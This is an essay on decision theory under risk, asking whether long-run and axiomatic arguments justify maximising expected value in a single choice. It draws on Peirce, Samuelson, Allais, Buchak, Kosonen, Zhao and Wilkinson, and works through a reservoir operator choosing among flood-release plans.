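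In the 1903 lecture about the frightened steamer passenger, Peirce also pointed out that proportions in an endless collection depend on its order. One in three whole numbers seems to be divisible by three, but if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 6, 9, 4, 12, 5, 15, 18 and so on, the proportion becomes three in five. A long-run frequency therefore belongs to cases taken in a particular sequence, which makes it even less clear how it applies to the passenger's own crossing.

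Peirce's solution was to widen the man's interests. He thought a person reasons logically about chances only if he cares about an unlimited community, extending beyond his own species and geological epoch. A soldier who rushes a wall knows he will probably be shot, but he also cares whether his regiment takes the fort. In the same way, someone who cares about everybody who will ever face such a draw has a reason to want them all to choose the red pack. Peirce allowed that a man who is less selfless can still recognise that such a person would reason correctly, and choose as that person would.

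The philosopher Hilary Putnam found this incredible. In *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, he says that if he faced everlasting torment, he would choose the better pack first and foremost to avoid torment himself, not to support a rule that benefits humanity. He also points out that if the only reason to be reasonable were that it succeeds more often over time, a person near death, with few bets left to make, would have hardly any reason to follow the probabilities. He concludes that we have a primitive obligation to be reasonable, which we can't derive from the long run or from concern for others, and which he can't explain further.

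Putnam seems right about the motive. A patient who prefers a surgeon with a 1% death rate to one with a 10% death rate isn't thinking of other patients. But Putnam's answer abandons the long-run argument, because it treats acting on probabilities in a single case as a starting point instead of explaining it by repetition.

The card puzzle also doesn't settle the operator's choice. Both packs offer the same two outcomes, so the man needs only the principle that a higher chance of the better outcome is preferable. The operator has to decide how much Trim's slight chance of a much larger loss should count against its likely small saving, so she can agree with Peirce and Putnam about the cards and still choose Halve.

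Peirce's solution would give her a reason to choose Trim if she cared equally about every reservoir there will ever be, because Trim leads to a smaller total loss over enough of them. But she can care about the whole community without adding up its losses, and she may think that the residents of one ruined town have a complaint that small savings elsewhere don't resolve.

### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

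Samuelson's lunch colleague turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but wanted a hundred such bets. He rejected the inference from accepting the series to accepting a single bet. His preference isn't obviously foolish. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* puts the chance of losing any money on them at about one in 2,300 and quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that no sane person would refuse the hundred bets.

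Samuelson proved that the colleague's preference can nevertheless conflict with expected utility theory, in which a person assigns each outcome a utility and maximises the average. Suppose the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Then, after ninety-nine bets, he would refuse the hundredth whatever he had won or lost, so he prefers ninety-nine bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning, he prefers ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none.

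Like the long-run argument, this theorem links the series to the single bet. In the long-run argument, a person should accept the single bet because the series is attractive, whereas Samuelson concludes that a person should refuse the series because the single bet is unattractive. Someone who likes the series but dislikes the single bet can't tell from the link alone which judgement to give up.

The condition about wealth is hard to meet. A person with the utility function $U(x)=-e^{-ax}$, whose willingness to bet never changes with wealth, refuses the $200 against $100 bet if $a$ is above about 0.0048 per dollar. But then he must also refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning any sum, however large. Few people are so cautious at every level of wealth. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be acceptable to someone who would take the single bet if he were richer, provided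 that the penalty for losses at lower levels of wealth was not infinite.

Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999) developed this exception. According to Hammarlid's *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (2002), only people with linear or exponential utility functions reject the same gambles at all levels of wealth, and Ross identified a class of other utility functions with which a person will accept a long enough series of good bets. A person who maximises expected utility can therefore refuse one bet but accept many. Their choice depends on whether, as bets are added, the chance of a large loss shrinks faster than the pain of such losses grows.

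That condition fails for some common utility functions. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, studies people who become more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer, and finds that additional bets can make an offer less attractive to them. With the function $U(W)=-1/W$, a person needs at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. Part of that increase arises because losing all eleven bets costs $1,100 and Whelan doesn't allow wealth to fall below $1.

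Stefánsson defends the colleague in another way. Samuelson's proof assumes that if a person would refuse the last bet after every possible result of the earlier ones, he should also refuse to include it in the package beforehand. Stefánsson replies that there is still a reason to include it, since it may win. Someone who cares about the spread of the whole package may reasonably judge the package differently from the single bet. Anyone who accepts the usual axioms for expected utility will reject this reply.

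Samuelson thought that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of one hundredth the size, each winning $2 or losing $1. Together, these bets have the same expected gain as the single large bet, $50, but a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150. The operator would benefit in the same way from sharing her losses with the operators of other reservoirs, but not from facing a hundred storms in succession.

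### What people do with one play and with many

Psychologists have tested whether people judge repeated gambles differently from single ones. The usual test uses the common-ratio effect. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, so expected utility theory doesn't allow the preference to reverse. In *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, Keren and Wagenaar (1987) compared choices about gambles played once with choices about repeated ones, and concluded that violations found with unique gambles don't necessarily carry over to repeated ones.

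Later evidence suggests a smaller difference between single and multiple plays. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* reports seven studies with 2,391 participants, in which multiple plays reduced violations of expected utility theory on average but didn't eliminate them. When the same participants answered both questions, the pattern that violates the theory almost always remained the most common. Prompts to think about the long run made no reliable difference.

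People also misjudge how repetition changes a gamble. In *Investment decisions and time horizon*, business graduate students priced simple gambles that they would play once, five times or fifty times. They correctly expected the spread of outcomes to grow with the number of plays, but their judgements of risk followed the chance of losing money more closely than the spread. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, found that many people who declined a series of gambles accepted it once they saw the distribution of its total results. Some people therefore refuse repeated bets because they miscalculate the combined outcomes, not because of a considered aversion to risk.

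The psychologist Lola Lopes doubted that the long run should guide short-run choices. In a 1981 computer simulation, she had a hundred businesses sell the St Petersburg gamble for only $100 a play. The gamble has an infinite expected payout, so selling it at any price loses money on average. After a million plays each, ninety of the businesses were still in profit. The simulation shows how long an average can remain irrelevant to most of those who face the gamble, though it leaves out what happens to the customers of the ten failed businesses. In *When time is of the essence* (1996), Lopes defended rules based on the probability of reaching a target.

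### Acting on what will probably happen

If averages suit only the long run, a person who chooses once might instead act on the most probable state. *A Comment on Expected Utility Theory*, a post on a rationality forum, proposes this for any one-off choice in which one state is overwhelmingly likely. Its author had asked people to choose between a certain $250,000 and a 10% chance of $10 million. More than 85% took the certain sum, although the gamble's expected value is $1 million. The author argued that this average is a poor guide when the result must be either nothing or $10 million.

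Commenters replied that the example doesn't count against expected utility theory, because the first $250,000 can have more utility than each later $250,000. The author later called the post premature.

The rule does worse in the reservoir example. The author put the threshold for "overwhelmingly likely" at about 90%, which is the probability of a calm storm. The rule therefore selects Keep, the plan with the largest worst-case loss. People turn to such rules because an average seems to give too little protection against disaster, but this one leaves unlikely disasters out altogether, so an operator who followed it would never insure against them.

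The rule also depends on how finely she divides the states. If she splits calm storms into twelve equally probable columns, one for each month, each column has a probability of 0.075. A severe storm, at 0.09, is then the most probable state, so the rule switches to Trim even though the weather and the dam haven't changed.

She could avoid this difficulty by comparing plans two at a time and choosing the one more likely to turn out better. Dividing the calm column doesn't affect these comparisons, because she adds the months back together. Samuelson considered this rule because it fits his colleague's wish to accept the hundred bets. But it also favours taking a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would accept.

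He then proved that the rule can lead in a circle. Suppose gamble X wins $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses $100, Y leaves a person's money unchanged, and Z loses $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise wins $100. X will probably do better than Y, and Y will probably do better than Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z will probably do better than X, because X does better only when X wins $1 and Z loses $1, a probability of about 26%. A person following the rule would therefore exchange any of the three gambles for another.

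The four reservoir plans can't form such a circle, because a calm storm has a probability of 0.90 and so decides every comparison. The Keep plan wins all its comparisons, and would still win them if the loss from an extreme storm were a thousand times larger.

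## Expected utility and risk-weighted utility in a single choice

Another defence of averaging applies even to a single gamble. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising average utility. Utility in their sense need not be proportional to money or lives, so an operator can accept their proof and still refuse to minimise her expected loss of either.

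### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of prizes with known probabilities. Each reservoir plan is a lottery over three losses. *Why MEU?*, a textbook chapter on maximising expected utility, lists five conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
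- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that she gets the same thing in both cases if the chance doesn't come off.
- **Reduction.** If the prizes of a lottery are themselves lotteries, she looks only at the overall probabilities of the final prizes.

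The proof builds the average out of these probabilities. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any outcome in between is exactly as good to her as some chance $p$ of the best outcome with the worst otherwise, and this $p$ becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, she can replace every outcome of a plan with its equivalent gamble and like the plan just as much as before. The plan now always ends in the best outcome or the worst, and by reduction only the overall probability of the best one matters. For a plan $a$ whose outcome in state $s$ has utility $u(a,s)$, that probability is

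$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s),$$

which is the plan's expected utility. She prefers the plan with the larger sum because it is equivalent to a better chance of the best outcome. Peirce's card-drawer needed only the same principle to choose the mostly red pack, and neither he nor the operator has to imagine a second draw.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change any preferences.

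Continuity is the axiom that people are most likely to reject when the stakes are high. An operator who holds that no saving could justify any chance of flooding the town violates it, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. She probably drives to work, though, and if so, she already accepts a tiny chance of the worst outcome for herself, death, in exchange for the modest gain of saving an hour.

### Value and utility

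Utility in this sense differs from value, which measures how good an outcome is. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, illustrates the difference with a donor who can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson thinks it overwhelmingly plausible that each cure is as valuable as the last. If so, the gamble has the higher expected value, 1.01 cures against 1. The donor's utility, however, can be any increasing function of value. If 101 cures have only 50 times the utility of one, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 against 1 for the certain cure, so the certain cure is better. The donor may still agree that the hundredth cure matters as much as the first, but be unwilling to gamble.

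The donor's utility function is concave, meaning that it flattens as outcomes improve. With a concave function, each extra million lost reduces utility more than the one before. Suppose the operator's disutility, the utility she loses, is proportional to some power of the loss $L$. Each row below describes an operator who obeys all five axioms.

| Disutility proportional to | Plan with the highest expected utility | Most she would pay to remove a 1% chance of losing 500 million |
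|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt L$ | Keep | 0.05 million |
| $L$ | Trim | 5 million |
| $L^2$ | Halve | 50 million |
| $L^8$ | Empty | 281 million |

The theorem therefore doesn't favour Trim over the other plans. Minimising expected loss in money is right for an operator with the second row's utility function, but the axioms don't require her to have it. Likewise, minimising expected deaths needs a further argument that utility should be proportional to lives.

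Suppose a thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them, picked at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The first option gives each person a 0.1% chance of survival and the second gives each a 1% chance, so all of them would want her to gamble. This seems a good reason to value outcomes in proportion to the number of lives saved in this case, but it depends on what the people in danger would want, which is not part of the axioms.

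Philosophers also disagree about what the utility function measures. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, distinguishes realists, who think it measures a strength of desire that exists before any choice, from constructivists, who think it is only the quantity whose average a person's preferences maximise. On either view, the theorem gives the operator less guidance than it seems to. On the constructivist view, she can't use her utilities to decide between Trim and Halve, because her preference between those plans helps to determine the utilities. On the realist view she can, but the theorem doesn't prove that the function it constructs matches the strength of her desires. Some critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also point out that any preferences that fit an expected-utility description fit other descriptions on which she maximises something else.

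### Independence and the Allais choices

Most of the dispute about the axioms concerns independence. The argument for it is that if two options lead to the same result in some state, that state gives the decision-maker no reason to prefer either, so she should compare them only in states where their results differ.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people don't maximize expected utility. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

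| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| $L_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $L_3$ | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| $L_4$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer $L_1$ to $L_2$ because they will probably get nothing either way, and a 10% chance of five million looks better than an 11% chance of one million. But they prefer $L_4$ to $L_3$, because $L_4$ makes them millionaires for certain. The two choices differ only in the last column, and within each choice that column is the same for both lotteries. Preferring $L_4$ to $L_3$ requires

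$$0.11\,u(1)>0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0),$$

while preferring $L_1$ to $L_2$ requires the opposite inequality. No utility function satisfies both, however concave it is.

In a 1968 experiment by Kenneth MacCrimmon, about 40% of participants made Allais's choices. When he then showed them a written argument for each side, 80% thought the argument for Allais's choices was more logical, although only 50% did in a second version. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) takes such results as evidence that people don't regard these preferences as a slip. The results are some evidence about what people find reasonable, but at least half of the participants in MacCrimmon's experiments didn't make Allais's choices themselves.

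Leonard Savage thought the preferences were irrational. Other defenders of expected utility say that the table leaves out part of the outcome. A person who picks $L_3$ and draws ticket 11 gets nothing and also knows that she turned down a certain million, so her outcome is worse than getting nothing under $L_1$. Redescribing outcomes in this way is sometimes clearly right. *Why MEU?* cites an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. She cares about fairness, so "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat".

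If anyone may redescribe outcomes at will, however, the axioms no longer rule out any preference. The philosopher John Broome therefore allows a new distinction between outcomes only if it justifies a preference between them. The operator might reasonably count it as an extra harm that she flooded a town she could have protected. She would still have to say how large that harm is, and she shouldn't work backward to the figure from a preference for Halve.

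### Money pumps

Defenders of the axioms also argue that people who violate them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with C, pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has C again and is three pence poorer.

As *Why MEU?* points out, this works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows the whole sequence, she can see that she would swap A for C at the last stage, so the second swap would lead her from B to C, and she stops at B. The chapter then describes a sequence that exploits her even if she looks ahead. In one such sequence, she starts with A and can pay a penny to keep it for good. If she doesn't pay, she must either take B or go on to a final stage, where she can have A or C. She knows that she would take C at the final stage, and would therefore take B at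 the stage before. Since she prefers A to B, she pays the penny, though she could have kept A for free by declining every offer.

A similar scheme works against a man with the Allais preferences. Suppose he will hear whether his ticket is among the first eleven before he learns its number. If it is, he can choose between a certain million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million.

If he would then take the certain million and he holds $L_1$, he expects to swap when he hears the news. The swap would turn $L_1$ into $L_2$, which he likes less. If he would take the gamble and he holds $L_4$, he expects to swap it for $L_3$, which he likes less than $L_4$. In either case, he would pay something now for a promise that nobody will offer him the swap, even though he could refuse it.

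He avoids the payment if he makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. This requires him to act against the preference he has when the offer arrives, and Wilkinson calls the principle somewhat controversial.

The reservoir operator might object that nobody will offer her a series of trades while the storm approaches. A defender of the argument can reply that the lost penny is only a symptom of conflicting preferences. This reply is convincing for cyclic preferences, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option even if she chooses only once. It is less convincing for independence. The Allais chooser has a clear favourite in each of his choices. His preferences conflict only if he ought to rank two gambles the same way before and after he learns that his ticket isn't one for which both gambles pay the same, and people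 who reject independence deny that he ought to.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak thinks expected utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for caution. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have $50 for certain than risk getting nothing. Both choose a certain $50 over a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, and expected utility theory has to explain both choices by a utility curve that flattens as the amount of money increases.

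The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation has strange consequences. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. If a concave utility function explains this, then at a wealth of $340,000 she must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet, so caution about small bets probably has another cause.

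Buchak's alternative adds a risk function $r$, which turns the probability of doing at least so well into a weight. Order the possible utilities of an option from worst to best, $u_1\le u_2\le\dots\le u_n$. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

$$REU(a)=u_1+\sum_{j=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{utility at least }u_j)\big)\,(u_j-u_{j-1}).$$

Risk-weighted utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement in utility, multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of doing at least that well. The function $r$ must never decrease, with $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $25 to someone who values money linearly, because the one-half probability of winning $100 gets a weight of one quarter.

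This risk function also allows the Allais preferences. If five million dollars is worth twice as much to a person as one million, lotteries $L_1$ to $L_4$ have values 0.02, 0.0121, 0.9901 and 1, so she prefers $L_1$ to $L_2$ and $L_4$ to $L_3$.

For the reservoir, let utility be the loss with a minus sign. Trim's worst result is −500. The operator has a 0.99 probability of improving on that by at least 492 and a 0.90 probability of improving by a further 3, so

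$$REU(\text{Trim})=-500+0.99^2\times492+0.90^2\times3=-15.4.$$

| Plan | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility, $r(p)=p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | −11.8 | −23.3 |
| Trim | −10.22 | −15.4 |
| Halve | −12.7 | −13.4 |
| Empty | −30 | −30 |

Halve is now the best plan, although the operator still counts every million equally and uses the same probabilities as before. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) describes a theory in which an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the probability of a strictly better outcome. The extreme storm brings the worst outcome under the first three plans, and its weight rises from 0.01 to 0.0199. The weight of a calm storm falls from 0.90 to 0.81.

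With $r(p)=p^2$, the worst outcome never gets a weight of more than twice its probability, so this is a fairly mild form of caution. With $r(p)=p^k$, Halve is the best plan when $k$ is between about 1.6 and 47, and Empty is best above that. The most extreme risk function is zero for every probability below 1, which makes a person look only at the worst outcome of each option.

Buchak thinks a person may decide for herself how far to accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better, just as she decides what she wants. Her theory thus permits the operator to choose Halve without requiring it. Expected utility theory also permits Halve if the operator's disutility is steeper for large losses, so we can't tell from the reservoir choice alone which theory describes her better.

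### Objections to risk weighting

The philosopher James Joyce, in a commentary on Buchak's work, argued that the Allais preferences need no new theory. People overvalue losses relative to what they see as the status quo, which can change with the wording of a choice. A guaranteed million feels like something they already own. Both he and Buchak regard these tendencies as irrational.

Buchak replies that people can have the same preferences for different reasons. She cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver, who put similar choices about health to 38 people. Fourteen had the Allais preferences, and seven of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three gave a mix of both. Seven people are too few to settle much, but neither explanation seems to cover everyone.

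Joyce's other objection concerns Jacob, who values money linearly and has $r(p)=p^2$. One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3. Another offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Jacob considers each offer separately. The bet is worth only 9 cents to him, and he would want at least 51 cents to sell it, so he refuses both offers and misses a certain profit of 40 cents.

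Buchak answers that Jacob should consider the offers together if he knows both are coming. Together they carry no risk, so he accepts them. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he misses the profit through ignorance, and she sees nothing irrational in that. Her reply seems adequate for Jacob, but it means he can't price a bet without knowing what other risks he holds or expects. The operator's ranking of the four plans may likewise change once she considers her other decisions.

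Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that a million dollars is also a gamble over the lives a person might lead with the money, not a final outcome. Replacing that gamble with its expected utility does not change the answer in expected utility theory, but Buchak's formula needs the final outcomes. When they replaced each sum of money with a bell-shaped spread of possible utilities, they found that risk weighting produced the Allais preferences only when the spreads were implausibly narrow.

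Buchak first replies that the spreads should be lopsided, since a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely, and she finds lopsided spreads that restore the preferences. Her second reply is that people asked about imaginary lotteries treat the million as simply good, so the theory should be tested on the choice as they see it. This second reply protects her account of the Allais choices but is of little use to the operator of a real dam, whose losses are uncertain. The difficulty is small for the reservoir. If Trim's loss of 500 million in an extreme storm is replaced by an even chance of losing nothing or 1000 million, Trim's risk-weighted value moves only from −15.36 to −15.44.

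### Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Expected loss can give too much weight to disaster, although the usual complaint is that it gives too little. Suppose a colleague tells the operator that releasing any water has one chance in a million of causing a loss of 2 trillion. This adds 2 million to the expected loss of every plan except Keep, which then has the lowest expected loss, at 11.8 million against 12.22 million for Trim. One chance in a billion of a loss of 2,000 trillion would give the same result. Risk weighting with $r(p)=p^2$ makes the problem worse, because it nearly doubles the weight of the imagined catastrophe.

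Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes the same problem for gains. A person has one year left to live, and the devil offers her ten happy years with a probability of 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. She accepts, and he keeps making new offers, each with ten times the years and 0.999 times the probability of the last. Each trade multiplies her expected years of life by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living $10^{50{,}000}$ years and will almost certainly die at once. Stopping after ten trades would have given her a 99% chance of ten billion years.

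Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any finite good and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some large enough good above getting the first good for certain. If utility has no upper limit, expected utility theory is fanatical, and so is Buchak's theory with $r(p)=p^2$, since a larger prize can always make up for a smaller weight.

Kosonen presents several arguments for fanaticism from principles that seem harmless. In a small-number version of one argument, Safe saves one life for certain, and Risky has a 28% chance of saving four. On a distant planet that nobody here can affect, between zero and three lives will be saved, depending on the same chance event that determines Risky's outcome.

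| | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe and planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky and planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last two rows contain the same totals, but with Risky the total is more likely to be four and less likely to be one. Risky therefore gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. This is called stochastic dominance, and it makes Risky better when the planet is counted. If events on a planet that nobody can affect shouldn't change what people do here, Risky is also better when the planet isn't counted. With a million possible results on the planet instead of four, the same reasoning supports taking a chance of barely one in a million.

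A person who rejects fanaticism has to give up one of these two principles, and neither is easy to give up. But Kosonen shows that fanatics are also open to a money pump, based on the St Petersburg gamble, whose expected payout is infinite. They prefer another play to any finite prize, so they will pay in advance to stop themselves from trading a prize away. She leaves open whether arguments from infinite gambles carry over to finite ones.

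One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a limit on utility. Kosonen notes that the standard axiom systems typically require one anyway. If $y$ years of life have a utility of $y/(y+1000)$, which never reaches 1, the devil's victim stops after six trades, with a 99.4% chance of a million years.

The drawback of a limit on disutility is that differences near the limit hardly count. Suppose the operator's disutility for a loss of $L$ million is $L/(L+1000)$. A rise in the loss from 1 trillion to 1,000 trillion is then no worse for her than the loss of her first million. She also chooses Keep, because she cares less about each extra million as the loss grows. If she puts the limit far beyond any loss in the table, she can have almost any attitude to ordinary floods. But Kosonen warns that a large enough catastrophe short of the limit can then dominate her choice even at a very small probability.

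Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. In its simplest form, the operator assumes that no outcome with a probability below some threshold will happen, and maximises expected utility over the rest. The threshold is hard to justify. At 2%, she would ignore the extreme storm and choose Keep. At one in 10,000, she would take the storm seriously and dismiss her colleague's story, which looks sensible. But small risks add up. An agency that takes a thousand independent risks, each with a probability just below one in 10,000, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster, yet it would ignore every one of those risks. Kosonen adds that discounting small probabilities leads to money pumps.

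A variant ignores only what the decision maker knows won't happen. The operator may know that her colleague made the story up, but she doesn't know that the storm won't be extreme. This rule is better than a fixed cutoff, but it is hard to apply when people disagree about what she knows.

### Comparing one choice with others

Any single choice from the reservoir table is consistent with the axioms, since each of the four plans maximises expected utility for some increasing utility function. The axioms, like Buchak's theory, rule out any plan that loses more than Halve in every storm. Otherwise, they constrain the operator only by linking this choice to others that she makes or would make.

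The operator can use these links to test her reasons without facing a second storm. If she chooses Halve because her disutility grows with the square of the loss, she should be willing to pay 50 million to remove a 1% chance of losing 500 million. If she chooses it because she has Buchak's risk function with $p^2$, and each million counts equally, she should pay only about 10 million. If paying 50 million seems absurd to her, squared loss doesn't describe her preferences, even though it leads to the plan she wanted.

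The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Savage's version derives them from a person's preferences, so it guarantees that her probabilities are consistent with one another but not that they are accurate. An operator wrongly convinced that extreme storms never happen can satisfy every axiom and still keep the reservoir full.

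## One large decision among many smaller ones

The operator faces this storm only once, but she will make thousands of other decisions in her career, and operators elsewhere will face other storms. Some philosophers think the long-run argument therefore still applies. If every choice belongs to a longer series, an average may be a good guide even to a choice that never recurs.

### A policy for the whole series

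In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines an official responding to a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The other is certain to save 400. The gamble saves 500 people on average, but Zhao accepts that many people would prefer the certain 400, and he sees nothing obviously wrong with that.

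Now suppose disease agencies around the world face a hundred such choices, with independent results. Always gambling saves fewer people than always playing safe only if fewer than 40 gambles succeed. Zhao puts the chance of a worse result at 2.8%, but his figure seems to include the case of exactly 40 successes, in which both policies save 40,000 people. The chance that gambling does strictly worse is about 1.8%.

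A risk-averse person may give a bad result extra weight however unlikely it is, so Zhao bases his argument on what she would want for the whole series of choices rather than on this small number. He claims that nearly everyone, including most risk-averse people, would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the higher expected value, provided the series is long and "well-behaved" and the results are independent. The choices needn't resemble one another. He then argues that a person should make each choice as her preferred policy requires, so the official should gamble even if she meets only one epidemic.

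The claim about preferences builds on Ross's work on adding risks. A person will accept a long enough series of favourable independent gambles if her utility function $U$ satisfies

$$\lim_{x\to-\infty}U(x)\,e^{ax}=0\quad\text{for every } a>0,$$

which means that her utility must not fall exponentially as her losses grow. Zhao calls anyone who fails this condition extraordinarily risk-averse. Someone with $U(x)=-4^{-x}$, for example, would rather lose $50 for certain than face one chance in $10^{30}$ of losing $100.

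But the condition also excludes people who seem ordinary. Suppose the operator's disutility for a loss of $L$ million is $e^{L/500}$. She would pay about 8.5 million to remove a 1% chance of losing 500 million, which is less than twice the expected loss. She chooses Halve, and would choose it in every storm of a series of any length. Her caution becomes extreme only for losses much larger than those in the reservoir table. For example, she would pay about 6.5 billion to remove a 0.1% chance of losing 10 billion. Losses that large matter to the proof because a long series could produce them, but they may have little to do with her attitude to a single storm.

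### Sticking to the plan

Even if the official prefers the policy of gambling, she might ask why she should follow it in a single case. Zhao's answer is resolute choice, the principle that one should adopt the best overall plan and then carry it out. The alternative he discusses at greatest length is sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts what she will do later and works backward from her last decision.

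Suppose the official has Buchak's risk function $r(p)=p^2$ and values each life equally. A single gamble is worth 250 lives to her, so in her last decision she would choose the certain 400. In the decision before that, she knows she will save 400 people later whatever she does now, so she again chooses the certain 400. The same reasoning applies to every earlier decision, so she makes the safe choice all hundred times and saves 40,000 people. Yet a hundred gambles taken together are worth about 47,200 lives to her. Zhao thinks it is irrational for her to end up with the series she likes less when she could have had the other by sticking to a plan.

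Sophisticated choice doesn't always unravel like this. Suppose instead that her utility is the square root of the number of people she saves in total, and that she faces the disease twice. If she has saved nobody by her second decision, she plays safe. But if she has already saved 400, gambling has an expected utility of

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{1400}+\tfrac12\sqrt{400}\approx 28.7,$$

against $\sqrt{800}\approx28.3$ for playing safe, so she gambles. She also gambles if she has saved 1,000. Knowing this, she gambles in her first decision too, since that has an expected utility of about 29.1, against 28.7 for playing safe. Wilkinson makes the general point that later decisions change how a present risk looks. Sophisticated choosers therefore often agree with expected value early in a series, and the argument doesn't depend entirely on resolute choice.

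Zhao concedes that someone with only a few decisions left may have no reason to adopt the policy. A young official should then gamble with the 1,000 patients, while an official close to death should save 400 for certain. He replies that past commitments, such as promises, often affect what people should do. But a promise gives someone a claim to have it kept, whereas these patients have no interest in how many more decisions the official will make.

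The philosopher Johanna Thoma used similar reasoning against Buchak's theory in 2019. As Wilkinson presents her argument, a resolute person who follows the theory will treat a long run of small gambles almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, so the theory offers no real alternative to averaging.

### How many decisions it takes

Wilkinson set out to prove what Thoma's argument needs. His theorems concern two options, one with a higher expected value than the other. Under Buchak's theory, a person prefers enough repetitions of the option with the higher expected value if her risk function is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Under expected utility theory, he says, she does so if her aversion to a given gamble either rises steadily or falls steadily as she gains more. He also argues that she needn't repeat the same choice. If she faces it once and a long enough run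 of other independent risks follows, she again prefers the higher expected value. (These other risks must keep adding up. If each is half the size of the last, they never produce enough spread.)

The results for expected utility also need Zhao's condition. A person with the utility function $u(v)=v-e^{-v}$ becomes steadily less cautious as she gains, as Wilkinson requires, but she rejects every series of two or more coin tosses in which she wins 2 or loses 1 on each toss.

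The theorem applies to a long enough series of decisions but doesn't specify the length required. To find that length, Wilkinson returns to the donor who can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. Wilkinson calculates how many times the donor must face this choice before she prefers to gamble every time.

| Attitude to risk | Wilkinson's count | Count from the formula |
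|---|---|---|
| $r(p)=p^2$ | 11 | about 320,000 |
| $r(p)=p^4$ | 55 | about 1.07 million |
| Square-root utility | more than 2,540 | the same |
| Logarithmic utility, $\ln(v+1)$ | 5,060 | the same |
| Exponential utility | never | never |

His counts for Buchak's theory appear to be mistaken. With $r(p)=p^2$, eleven gambles are worth only about 1.1 cures, far less than eleven certain ones. Eleven is the point at which the gambles become worth more than a single certain cure. When the total follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this risk function values it at $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or about $\mu-0.564\sigma$. Each gamble adds only 0.01 cures to the donor's expected advantage but has a standard deviation of about 10 cures, so she needs

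$$0.01n>0.564\times10.05\sqrt n,$$

which gives $n$ of about 320,000. The mistake doesn't weaken Wilkinson's case. He argues that risk aversion can survive the long run, and on these figures it survives for much longer than he claimed.

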